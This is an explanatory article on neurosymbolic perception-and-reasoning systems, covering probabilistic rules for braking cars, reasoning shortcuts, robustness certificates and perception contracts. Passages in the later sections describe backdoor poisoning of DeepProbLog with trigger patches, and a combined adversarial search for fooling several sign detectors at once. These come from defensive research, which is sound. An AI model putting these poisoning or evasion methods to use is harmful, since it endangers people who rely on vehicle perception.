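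Reasoning can also fail because a symbol doesn't match the words in the rules. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) describes this failure in text problems. If one premise mentions a "CuteDog" and another a "Dog", and no rule states that every CuteDog is a Dog, the program can't connect the two premises and tends to return "Uncertain". Likewise, a perception layer that outputs "lorry in front" would not trigger a rule about a "car in front".

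### Hard symbols and probabilities

The simplest way to connect a perception layer to a reasoner is to turn its probabilities into hard symbols, by treating everything above 0.5 as true and everything else as false. This discards the network's doubt. If "red light" and "car in front" both have a probability of 0.4, both become false and the rules give no reason to brake. But the probability that at least one of them is true is

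1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.64

A reasoner that works with the probabilities themselves could therefore brake.

The calculation assumes that the two symbols are independent given the image. DeepProbLog, perhaps the best-known system that reasons with probabilities in this way, makes the same assumption. But glare can hide a light and a car together, so the two may not be independent. If each has a probability of 0.4, the probability that at least one is present could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

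Keeping the probabilities also lets a system take a closer look when its confidence is low. Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, tested this on a simulated robot that stacks objects. Its symbols, such as "block A is on block B", had an F1 score of only 0.68. (F1 combines missed and false detections, and a perfect detector scores 1.) The robot still completed 90.7 per cent of its tasks, partly because of the closer looks, which raised its success rate by 4.7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the task.

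This works only if the probabilities are roughly calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the symbols given a probability of 0.9 are true. Wu and Yu's theoretical guarantee for the planner also depends on calibration. If glare causes a network to give a real red light a probability of 0.05, a robot or car that rechecks only uncertain symbols will not recheck the light.

### Adding up the possible worlds

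A reasoner can use weighted model counting to find the probability that a set of rules holds. A "world" assigns true or false to every symbol, and its weight is the product of the probabilities of those assignments. Weighted model counting adds up the weights of all the worlds that satisfy the rules.

In the braking system of Manginas and colleagues, the network that proposes to brake or accelerate ends in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Braking and accelerating are therefore two outcomes of one choice, which leaves eight possible worlds. Five of them satisfy the rules. With the probabilities 0.7 for brake, 0.3 for accelerate, 0.6 for red light and 0.8 for car in front, their weights are:

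| Action | Red light | Car in front | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Yes | Yes | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336 |
| Brake | Yes | No | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.084 |
| Brake | No | Yes | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.224 |
| Brake | No | No | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.056 |
| Accelerate | No | No | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024 |

The total is 0.724. The four braking worlds add up to the probability of braking, so the sum simplifies to

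P = brake + accelerate × (1 − red) × (1 − car)

Listing the worlds soon becomes impractical because each extra yes-or-no symbol doubles their number. A driving dataset with 21 of these symbols has about 2.1 million worlds per frame. Many systems therefore use knowledge compilation, which converts the rules once into a circuit of "and", "or" and "not". For each new frame, the program replaces "and" with multiplication, "or" with addition, and "not" with subtraction from 1.

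The compiler first has to make the alternatives in each "or" mutually exclusive. Adding the probabilities of "red light" and "car in front" would give 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, which cannot be a probability. The compiler can rewrite the condition as "red light, or no red light but a car in front", and the sum becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92.

### How glare can raise the score

Suppose now that there really is a red light and a car in front, and that glare hides both. The network that should detect them gives each a probability of 0.05. The one that proposes the action receives the same frame and gives braking a probability of 0.1 and accelerating 0.9. Then

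P = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.91

The probability that the rules hold has risen from 0.724 to about 0.91, although the car is about to run a red light. If the reasoner were given the true values, 1 for both the red light and the car, this probability would be only 0.1.

P is high here because the two networks' outputs agree. It measures how well the proposed action fits the reported symbols, and "accelerate" fits "no red light and no car" very well. The same patch of glare caused errors in both networks, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

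Manginas and colleagues count a frame as robust if P stays above 0.5 for every image in its perturbation set. The glare frame could meet this definition. A proof would show that small changes to the frame never make the action break the rules as applied to the reported symbols, but not that those symbols match what is on the street.

### Carrying ranges through the rules

A verifier has to find the lowest value of P over a whole perturbation set. Bound propagation gives a range for each network output, and the verifier then needs the range of P. Take these ranges:

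brake 0.6 to 0.9, red 0.3 to 0.4, car 0.1 to 0.2

If every other probability stays fixed, P changes along a straight line as one of them changes. Its lowest and highest values therefore occur where each probability is at one end of its range. P is lowest when braking is least likely and the two hazards are most likely:

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.792

The highest value, at the opposite ends, is 0.963. Interval analysis gives a wider range because it treats brake and accelerate as separate quantities. It gets a lower bound of 0.648 by combining the lowest value of braking, 0.6, with the lowest value of accelerating, 0.1, although the two must add up to 1. Its upper bound is 1.152, which is impossible for a probability.

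For these two rules, it is easy to tell which ends give the lowest P. In a larger set of rules, raising one probability may increase or reduce P, depending on the others. An exact method may then have to try every combination of ends. With 20 symbols there are 1,048,576 combinations, and each requires a weighted model count.

Manginas and colleagues conclude that finding the exact bounds is NP^#P-hard when one starts from the rules themselves. #P, the counting counterpart of NP, contains problems of finding how many solutions exist. NP^#P covers searches in which checking each candidate, here a combination of ends, can require solving a counting problem.

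A special case in which some symbols can range from 0 to 1 and all the others are fixed at 0.5 shows why the problem is so hard. Finding the highest P then means choosing true or false for each symbol in the first group so that as many combinations of the remaining symbols as possible satisfy the rules. Deciding whether some choice satisfies the rules for more than half of those combinations is a well-known problem of exactly this difficulty.

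Compiling the rules in advance removes the repeated counting, but each frame still requires an NP-hard search. Manginas and colleagues avoid that search by joining the networks and the compiled circuit into one calculation. They then run interval analysis from the pixels to P.

### How errors accumulate

One test of this method used sums of handwritten digits. A network reads each digit, and the reasoner calculates the probability of each possible sum. The network reads 98 per cent of single digits correctly. If its mistakes are independent, it reads both digits of a pair correctly about 96 per cent of the time, and every digit in a set of five about 90 per cent of the time.

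Verified robustness falls faster. The next table shows the share of sums that the researchers proved robust at ε = 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level. The second column uses interval analysis throughout, and the third uses intervals for the network but exact bounds for the rules. The last column is a simple prediction that assumes each digit is equally likely to be proved robust and that a sum is proved robust only if all its digits are.

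| Digits | Intervals throughout | Exact bounds for the rules | Prediction from two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 86.1% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 76.7% | 78.3% | 78.1% |

The prediction is close to the exact results, so most of the fall from 90.6 to 76.7 per cent is what one would expect when more digits can be misclassified. With five digits, looser bounds in the reasoning account for only 1.6 percentage points.

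The exact method took far longer than the interval method, even though it could use up to 1,024 processor threads and the interval method used one. Within 72 hours, it finished fewer than 5 per cent of the examples with six digits at ε = 0.001 and none with five digits at ε = 0.01.

In the driving task, the proved share falls as the allowed change grows:

| Largest change ε | Frames proved to satisfy the rules |
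|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

Both networks label more than 96 per cent of unaltered frames correctly, so a network can score well on tests and still have no proofs at all at ε = 0.001. But the proved shares are only lower bounds, because the intervals used to compute them are loose. Using exact bounds for the two braking rules gave nearly identical results, so the looseness arises mainly inside the networks. Manginas and colleagues trained the networks without trying to make them easy to verify, and they expect certified training to make much larger changes provable, as it has for image classifiers.

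Another way to study how errors accumulate is to insert them directly, without a network. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) does this by starting with the correct symbols, flipping each one at random with a fixed probability, and passing the result to an exact circuit. Without flips, every answer was right. Because the rules were correct and the circuit added no error, any loss of accuracy came from the flipped symbols.

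How quickly perception errors degrade the answers depends on the rules. Suppose a system has 21 symbols and gets each one wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Then about 19 per cent of frames contain at least one wrong symbol. If the car should brake for any one of 20 hazards, about 18 per cent of frames on an empty road would trigger the brakes, because a single false alarm is enough. Missing a hazard matters less when several are present, because the car brakes if the system detects any of them. With both a red light and a car in front, the system would miss both in only one frame in 10,000. Glare could make that far more common, because it can hide both in the same frame.

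### Right answers from wrong symbols

Besides misreading particular images, the perception layer can learn the wrong meaning for a symbol. Labelling every symbol in every training image is expensive, so developers often supply only the correct final answer, such as "stop". Training then adjusts the network until the reasoner's answers are right. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the reasoner reaches the right answers from the wrong symbols.

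The rule "pedestrian or red light ⇔ stop" allows many shortcuts. The car should go when there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, and stop when there is only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. To get every action right, the network has to output "neither" in the first situation, but in each of the other three it can output any of the three combinations that lead to "stop". That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of assigning symbols, and only one of them is correct. More training images of these situations would not help, because all 27 produce the same actions.

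*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows how such a shortcut could become dangerous. Suppose a network has learned to report pedestrians as red lights. An ordinary car using this network stops for both. But if developers reuse the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance drives on when there are pedestrians on the road.

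A shortcut also undermines explanations and proofs. The car may stop for a pedestrian but report a red light as the reason. Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2025 overview that a proof that relies on the network's own symbol for "pedestrian" has the same weakness.

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) explains that shortcuts can arise in many kinds of system, whenever the rules allow a correct answer to follow from wrong symbols. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, correct final answers are not enough to determine the correct symbols. Some sets of rules do determine them, but this is hard to check. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Showing that no shortcut exists can require ruling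 out an enormous number of assignments, as can showing that a logic puzzle has no solution.

### How often shortcuts occur

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained networks to add two handwritten digits, using only the sums as labels. They used three training methods, including DeepProbLog, and a training set with every possible pair of digits. Depending on the method, between 83 and 100 per cent of the models that learned the sums almost perfectly had learned a shortcut.

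This can happen because a network that processes both images together can choose any two digits with the right sum. As *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes, it could report 8 and 2 for every pair that adds up to 10. When Marconato and colleagues changed the networks to process each digit separately, the shortcuts disappeared. If the same network reads each digit separately, it has to give two 3s the same value, and because they must add up to 6, that value has to be 3.

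In a second experiment, that solution failed when the training set contained only 16 of the 100 pairs, with even digits paired only with even ones and odd digits only with odd ones. The networks still read each digit separately, but one method scored 98.1 out of 100 on the sums and 0.3 on the digits. Labelling some digits and adding two training objectives raised the digit score to 96 or more for two of the methods, but only to 47 for the third. In a different test with very few pairs, training on sums and products together gave digit scores of at least 98 for all three methods. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* proposes providing only one labelled image of each digit as a reference.

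Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes with 21 symbols and four possible actions. Trained only on the actions, it scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for symbols. When they added symbol labels, the symbol score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2. Training on actions alone had therefore led the system to worse symbols and slightly better actions. The difficulty of recognising the symbols cannot fully explain the low symbol score, because the same system recognised them much better with labels.

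A system may get good results even when an image doesn't contain the information its symbols are meant to represent. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* compares two ways of classifying leaves by features such as their texture. A network trained through the classification program did much better than a general-purpose model that had to name the features. But people disagreed so much about the texture that they probably could not determine it from the pictures. The paper concludes that the trained network had memorised biases in the dataset. If so, its symbols could be wrong for photographs taken elsewhere.

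The braking system of Manginas and colleagues avoids this type of shortcut because the researchers labelled the red lights and the cars in front. With these labels, the network could not learn to swap the meanings of the two symbols, but it can still miss a red light in glare.

### New conditions and attacks

Rules can help a system with unfamiliar problems if its symbols remain correct. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) cites systems that learned to add short numbers and then added longer ones better than purely neural systems did, and others that learned to sort short lists and then sorted longer ones. The rules stay the same as these problems get larger. The paper calls for more tests of when rules make a system more robust, and of how the benefit depends on whether the rules still hold in the new setting. The rule about red lights still holds at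 dusk, but the dim light can affect whether the network detects a red light.

Rules also give limited protection when an attacker has tampered with the network's training. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that used the same image-processing layers in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*. They added a trigger, such as a small patch, to 10 per cent of the training images and gave those images false answers. The attacker could not change the rules. After training, both systems behaved almost normally until the trigger appeared.

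The researchers ran two attacks on traffic scenes, one to make the systems choose "forward" and one to cause any wrong action. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on images that the system had got right before the attack.

| Trigger | "Forward": ordinary network | "Forward": DeepProbLog | Any wrong action: ordinary network | Any wrong action: DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 97.9% | 97.3% | 94.6% | 95.7% |
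| Slight warping | 51.2% | 58.5% | 44.1% | 42.9% |
| Faint frequency pattern | 85.8% | 91.3% | 85.1% | 84.9% |
| Reflection | 91.3% | 91.3% | 83.2% | 81.5% |

The rules made little difference, because all 21 symbols came from the altered image. Once the trigger had changed the symbols to a combination that implied "forward", the reasoner correctly derived "forward". The trigger resembles a reflection that can occur on a real windscreen, although the attacker had trained the network to respond to it.

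The same false symbol can have different effects under different rules. In one task, the systems had to add a given number to a handwritten digit. With the patch as the trigger, an attacker who wanted a particular sum succeeded almost every time against the ordinary network but at most about 10 per cent of the time against DeepProbLog. The trigger could force one false digit, but the given number varied, so the sum varied too. An attacker who wanted any wrong sum still succeeded 92.6 per cent of the time. In multiplication, forcing the digit to 0 made the product 0 whatever the other number was, and the attack succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time. In the traffic scenes, the only target DeepProbLog never produced was "forward" and "stop" together, which its rules forbid.

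## When do rules stop a perception error?

A reasoner can stop a false symbol only if enough other symbols are right, and glare or an attacker can make many of them wrong at once.

### When another symbol leads to the same action

If the network misses a red light but detects a car in front, the braking rule still applies. Engineers call this logical masking.

Suppose a perception error in the braking system of Manginas and colleagues lowers the probability of "red" from 0.95 to 0.05. If the probability of "car" is 0.95 and the two symbols are independent, the probability of at least one hazard falls only from 0.9975 to 0.9525, and the vehicle still brakes. If the probability of "car" is 0.05, the probability of at least one hazard falls from 0.9525 to 0.0975. Any change in "red" is multiplied by (1 − car), so the error matters less when "car" is more probable.

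An error in one part of an "or" rule doesn't change the result when the other part is true, and an error in one part of an "and" rule doesn't change it when the other part is false. If a car braked only when both its camera and its radar detected an obstacle, a false alarm from the camera would have no effect on an empty road, but a miss by either sensor would prevent braking. Whether a rule masks an error also depends on the scene. If a car misses a red light at a junction with no other traffic, there is no second hazard to make it brake.

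### When two symbols contradict each other

Rules expose a perception error if the error produces a combination of symbols that they forbid. The braking rules allow all four combinations of "red light" and "car in front", so they can't expose an error in either symbol. The rule "a sign is a stop sign exactly when it is an octagon" forbids two of the four combinations of its symbols. If a system detects these two symbols separately, getting one wrong always produces a forbidden combination, but getting both wrong produces an allowed one.

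A contradiction shows that at least one symbol is wrong, but not which one. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, settle this by a weighted vote. Their system, KEMLP, adds detectors for the border and contents of a road sign to an ordinary sign classifier, the main network. It uses two kinds of rule:

octagon ⇒ stop sign

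stop sign ⇒ octagon

Suppose the main network's vote has a weight of 1 and each rule has a weight of 2. If stickers make the main network miss a stop sign, its vote contributes −1. The octagon detector still detects an octagon, so the first rule contributes +2. The total is +1, and the system reports a stop sign. If the main network instead mistakes a round sign for a stop sign, its vote contributes +1, but the second rule contributes −2 because there is no octagon, and the system rejects the label. If the main network's vote had a weight of 3, it would outweigh the rule in both cases and the system would keep the error.

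KEMLP learns the weights from data. Gürel and colleagues prove that the best weight for an extra detector is at least

ln [t(1 − u) / ((1 − t)u)]

where t is how often the detector gives its evidence when it should, and u is how often it gives it when it shouldn't. Both rates come from whichever is worse for the detector, ordinary images or attacked ones. With t = 0.9 and u = 0.1, the weight is at least 4.4. With 0.6 and 0.4, the lower limit is only 0.8. A mediocre shape detector that is hard to fool can therefore outvote an accurate network that is easy to fool.

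The researchers tested KEMLP on 12 types of road sign, with one rule of each kind for each type of sign. When they digitally added stickers to 40 stop signs, the main network recognised two of them and KEMLP recognised 35. Both recognised all 40 without stickers. A main network trained to cope with small patches covering part of a sign recognised 36 of the stickered signs without the rules and all 40 with them. The next table shows the accuracy of the ordinary main network on a larger set of signs, with and without the rules.

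| Change to the image | Main network alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Attack, 8 grey levels | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| Attack, 32 grey levels | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| Fog pattern designed to fool the main network | 59.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary simulated fog | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Altered contrast | 57.6% | 72.4% |
| Altered brightness | 85.5% | 89.6% |

The checks work only if the rules are true where the car drives. A rule that stop signs are octagons fails in Japan, where they are triangles. The rules also have to separate the signs that the network might confuse. Speed limit signs for 20, 50 and 120 have the same round border, so a border detector can't show that the network has confused them, and KEMLP needs separate detectors for the digits. Gürel and colleagues used only 12 of the 43 German sign types because the rest would have required many more detectors and rules.

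### When glare defeats every detector

Gürel and colleagues also prove that many weak detectors can add up to a very reliable system. In their simplest case, the main network is always right on ordinary images and always wrong on attacked ones. The system has n detectors for each kind of rule, all with the same rates t and u. Its accuracy is then at least

1 − e^(−2n(t − u)²)

With t = 0.8 and u = 0.2, this guarantees 51 per cent for one detector of each kind, 97 per cent for five and 99.9 per cent for ten. But the theorem assumes that the detectors' errors are independent given the correct label and whether the image is under attack. Bad light can easily violate this assumption.

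A plain majority vote shows how much this matters. Suppose three detectors each err 5 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The vote reduces the error rate from 5 per cent to 0.725 per cent. Now suppose that glare defeats all three in 1 per cent of cases, and that the 5 per cent applies to the other 99. The error rate becomes

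0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725 ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7 per cent. More than half of the remaining errors come from glare, and adding detectors doesn't remove them:

| Detectors | Independent errors only | With glare in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.725% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 0.116% | 1.11% |
| 7 | 0.019% | 1.02% |

The results for two kinds of fog in the KEMLP tests fit this pattern. The rules raised accuracy by 17 points against fog designed to fool the main network, but by only 2 against ordinary fog. The designed fog targeted one network, so the other detectors could often still correct that network's mistakes. Ordinary fog can obscure the border and digits as well. Part of the difference may also come from the researchers' settings, which assumed a different balance of ordinary and attacked images in the two tests. The rules still improved accuracy consistently when the researchers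 used one balanced setting for all 46 attacks and alterations.

Adding a different kind of sensor helps only if the rule for combining the sensors accounts for the causes of failure they share. If a car with two cameras and a radar follows the majority, glare that blinds both cameras will make it ignore an obstacle the radar detects. A rule that brakes when any one of the three reports an obstacle would avoid this. But if each sensor also raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, independently, that rule brakes needlessly about 14 per cent of the time on an empty road (1 − 0.95³).

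Repeated frames have the same weakness as repeated detectors. If a network misses a pedestrian in 5 per cent of frames, and the misses are independent, it misses her in five frames in a row about three times in ten million. But at 25 frames a second, five frames last only a fifth of a second, and glare from a low sun can last much longer and spoil all five.

### When the attacker knows the rules

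The attacks in the KEMLP table targeted only the main network, so an attacker who also targeted the other detectors might do much better. Parts of KEMLP have no gradient, so Gürel and colleagues couldn't run the usual search on the whole system. Instead, they trained a substitute network to imitate KEMLP's final labels, attacked the substitute, and tested the resulting images on KEMLP. But the substitute has no separate octagon detector, so a search on it doesn't directly look for changes that fool KEMLP's octagon detector. An attacker could also use smooth approximations of the parts that have no gradient.

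The rules also give an attacker a list of what to change. To pass off a stop sign as a speed limit of 50, the attacker has to change the main network's label, suppress the octagon, and make the other detectors report a round border and the digits 50. If all the detectors receive the same image, a single search can look for a change that does all of this:

find x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε that minimises L(main) + L(border) + L(digits)

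Each L measures how far one part of the system is from the output the attacker wants. Fooling several detectors is harder than fooling one, and for a small ε there may be no image that fools them all. If there is one, the false symbols it produces satisfy every rule, so the rules don't detect the error. The backdoor attacks on DeepProbLog in traffic scenes succeeded this way because the trigger could change all 21 symbols together.

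Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) state in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* that rules offer a chance of correcting an error as long as the attacker can't falsify all the detectors consistently. They calculated certificates for a system with 25 detectors, one for each of 18 kinds of primate and seven groups such as "great ape". Its rules include "gorilla ⇒ great ape" and "nothing is both a monkey and a lemur". To calculate the certificates, they used randomized smoothing to find a range for each detector's probability under any change up to a given size, then bounded the reasoner's output over those ranges.

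The table shows the share of cases certified as correct for changes up to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, with noise of σ = 0.25.

| Detectors under attack | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.2% | 20.2% |
| 20% | 59.9% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 53.2% | 20.1% |
| 50% | 34.2% | 20.0% |

The figures without rules hardly change with the share of detectors under attack, so they seem to describe only the detectors under attack. That makes them hard to compare with the figures with rules, and the fall within the latter is more informative. The researchers chose which detectors to attack at random. If every detector received the same altered image, the attack would reach all 25, but the image tests attacked no more than half.

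Rules can also lead a system to certify wrong answers. With 10 per cent of the detectors under attack, the system with rules certified an answer in 84.9 per cent of cases, but the answer was correct in only 76.2 per cent. Without rules, every certified answer was correct. Yang and colleagues note that if an attacker completely fools the gorilla detector, the rules may not distinguish a gorilla from a chimpanzee or an orangutan, because all three are great apes.

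The researchers attacked every detector in a different task, extracting share prices from news reports. The rules required the prices to agree with the reported rise or fall. When the attack lowered the confidence in each detector's top answer by 0.5, the certified share was 100 per cent with rules and 94.7 per cent without. When it lowered confidence by 0.9, the certified share was 58.8 per cent with rules and 38.4 per cent without. However, lowered confidence in the top answers is easier to correct than a false price with a matching false rise.

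In *CARE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) apply smoothing to the whole system instead. They run all the detectors and the reasoner on each noisy copy of the image and count each final label as a vote. The certificate then holds even against an attacker who knows all the rules and weights.

| Images | ℓ2 radius | Best earlier method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Words | 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
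| German road signs | 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |

Rules help here because the noise differs from copy to copy, so a detector that fails on one copy may work on the next. If the rules raise the share of correct votes from 80 to 95 per cent at σ = 0.5, the certified radius grows from 0.42 to 0.82. The gain is largest for words, where the system has a list of possible words and a few legible letters can be enough to identify the others. For road signs, the earlier method already certified most images, and the rules added only 1.1 points.

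As with other smoothed models, the certificates cover only small changes, and the vote can't correct for glare already in the image. CARE also replaces exact reasoning, which is #P-complete, with a neural network that imitates it. The running time then grows only in proportion to the number of rules, but the certificate shows only that the network's answer is stable, and a stable answer can still break the rules.

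### When the system can wait or look again

A reasoner can also abstain when a symbol is too uncertain. This requires probabilities that are calibrated in each kind of frame, not just on average. Suppose a network gives 1,000 symbols a probability of 0.95, and 950 of them are true. If 50 of the 1,000 come from frames with glare and only 25 of those are true, the network is right about 97 per cent of the symbols in clear frames but only 50 per cent of those in glare. A system that abstains below 0.9 would accept all 1,000 symbols.

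Contradictions are another reason to abstain. If the main network assigns a probability of 99 per cent to a speed limit sign and the border detector assigns 99 per cent to an octagon, at least one is wrong, even though both probabilities are high. In the braking system, if "red light" has a probability of 0.95, "car in front" has 0.05 and the second network gives "accelerate" 0.9, the probability that the rules hold drops to 0.14. The system could treat such a low value as a warning, but it gets no warning if both networks make matching mistakes.

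A moving car can't withhold judgement about a doubtful shape, because driving on is also a decision. At 50 kilometres an hour it covers 7 metres in half a second, and under hard braking it needs about 14 metres to stop. If the shape is 30 metres away, the car can take half a second to capture more frames and still stop in time. At 15 metres it has to brake at once. Slowing down while it captures more frames gives it more time but causes more needless braking.

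Wu and Yu's simulated robot has more time, because blocks on a table stay where they are. It can take a closer look or push an obstacle aside. Their theory gave a best confidence threshold of 0.73, and they used 0.7. The planner also uses links between symbols, such as the rule that a block with another block on top is not clear. It completed 94, 90 and 88 per cent of its runs on three stacking tasks, 10 to 14 percentage points more than the strongest rival planner.

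Each task had only 50 runs, so a success rate near 90 per cent has a standard error of about four points. If the researchers used the same number of runs to measure the benefit of looking again, the smallest reported gain, 4.7 points, could be due to chance. The quality of the symbols also depended heavily on the cut-offs that turn probabilities into symbols. Replacing one fixed cut-off with a separate one for each type of symbol raised the F1 score from 0.28 to 0.68.

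Wu and Yu distinguish three causes of uncertainty, and another look helps with some more than others. Random sensor noise averages out over several frames. A hidden object may come into view from another angle. But if the network errs because its training data lacked similar scenes, it may make the same mistake from the new angle. When a car faces a low sun, another frame from the same direction adds little, but a frame taken after a lorry has blocked the sun may show a pedestrian clearly.

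## What can be guaranteed about a system whose perception may be wrong?

Engineers can sometimes prove that a car will stop in time if its vision network's errors stay within a stated limit, even though nobody can prove that the network will recognise every pedestrian. The proof covers the controller and the brakes, which follow known rules and equations. Researchers usually check separately, by measurement, whether the errors stay within the limit.

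### Safe if the error is small enough

Suppose a camera system estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle 25 times a second and is never wrong by more than 3 metres. The car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, needs 14 metres to stop, and brakes as soon as the estimate is 18 metres or less. If the car doesn't brake after a frame, the estimate was above 18 metres, so the true distance was above 15. By the next frame the car has moved 0.56 metres, so the obstacle is still more than 14.4 metres away. The car therefore always has room to stop, as long as the obstacle was more than 15 metres away when it came into view.

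If glare hides the obstacle, though, the system gives no estimate, the 3-metre limit no longer holds, and the proof doesn't apply.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe the general form of this argument, which they call a perception contract. Let x be the true state of the vehicle, such as its distance from an obstacle, and let e stand for the light and weather. The perception layer returns the estimate h(x, e). The contract M(x) is the set of estimates that are acceptable in state x, and R is a set of safe states that the vehicle should never leave. The contract has to meet two conditions:

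conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x), for every x in R and every e in the stated range of conditions

correctness: if x is in R and the controller receives any estimate in M(x), the next state is also in R

In the braking example, M(x) runs from x − 3 to x + 3 metres. A program can check correctness because the controller and the equations of motion are known. Conformance depends on every image the camera might record, and earlier work on these contracts tested it only on samples.

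In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) derive the acceptable set of estimates from the safety requirement. They first fit linear functions that predict the network's typical estimate in each state. Around each prediction, they compute the largest set of estimates that keeps the vehicle safe, then measure how often the real network's estimates fall inside it. They tested this in simulation on a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of maize.

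In some conditions more than 90 per cent of the estimates matched, but in some states the match was poor. The proof doesn't cover an estimate outside the set, so even a 90 per cent match leaves up to one estimate in ten without a guarantee. Such an estimate may not cause an accident, because the next frame may correct it. The measurements are useful for deciding where the vehicle should be allowed to operate.

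Miao and colleagues use a contract in reverse while the vehicle is moving, working out from an estimate what the true state could be. If the estimated distance is 20 metres and the error is at most 3, the true distance is between 17 and 23, so a cautious car acts as if it were 17. They trained a network to output such ranges and tested it on simulated cars following another vehicle in various kinds of weather. The original system was unsafe in 45 scenarios. Using the ranges to correct its estimates kept the car safe in 33 of them and lengthened journeys by only 2.8 per cent on average. The researchers suspect that the other 12 failed because the learned ranges didn't always contain the true state.

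### An aircraft on a taxiway

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits a system into parts and proves what one part does on an assumption about the others. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply it to an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. With A as the assumption about perception, the argument is:

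if A holds, the controller keeps the aircraft on the taxiway

the camera and network satisfy A

therefore the aircraft stays on the taxiway

A program works out the assumption A automatically. It starts from the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway, works backwards to the estimates that would lead there, and forbids those estimates. A is the weakest sufficient assumption, meaning that every perception system that satisfies it keeps the aircraft safe, and any that violates it can let the aircraft leave the taxiway. It therefore specifies what the perception layer must do in terms of positions and headings.

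Păsăreanu and colleagues think proving the second line of the argument is infeasible, because nobody can model the camera, the network and the weather precisely enough. They propose checking A during operation instead. But A refers to the aircraft's true position, and the aircraft has only estimates of it, so they also compute a version that refers only to the estimates. This version may rule out more sequences, including some harmless ones. It also relies on the model of how the aircraft responds to commands.

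*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) tries to prove part of the link between position and image. It bounds how geometric changes alter the image, which gives a verifier a range of images for each range of states. Glare from a low sun isn't a geometric change, so this kind of proof doesn't cover it.

Another approach replaces the camera and network with a table of error rates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built such a table for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing taxiing system, from 11,108 images. These are the rates for the aircraft's heading:

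| True heading | Network: straight | Network: left | Network: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers the distance from the centre line. Together they show how errors affect the aircraft. If it is on the line and heading straight, the wrong estimates make the controller turn it right 26.6 per cent of the time and left 12.1 per cent. After a mistaken right turn, further errors cause a second right turn 3.7 per cent of the time. In the researchers' model, that second turn takes the aircraft beyond the permitted 35 degrees. The probability of this happening within two steps is therefore

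0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 0.01

A probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all such sequences, and for 30 steps it needed less than a tenth of a second. But the result assumes that the images are representative and that conditions don't change. The model also treats errors at successive steps as independent. If glare causes the same error at every step, the real risk can be much higher than the calculated one.

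Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check based on the network's internal values. The check accepted 82.1 per cent of the images, and the network got the heading right on 76 per cent of those, compared with 70 per cent without the check. When an image fails the check, the system takes another picture. It gives up after ten failures in a row, which a low sun could cause.

### What a test without failures shows

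The zero in the heading table means that the network never mistook left for right in 2,101 images. It could still do so occasionally. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Rates that would make this less than 5 per cent can be ruled out with 95 per cent confidence, which leaves

p ≤ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

For 2,101 images the limit is about 0.14 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system, but they left out errors that never occurred in the data. The calculation also covered no more than four steps within two hours.

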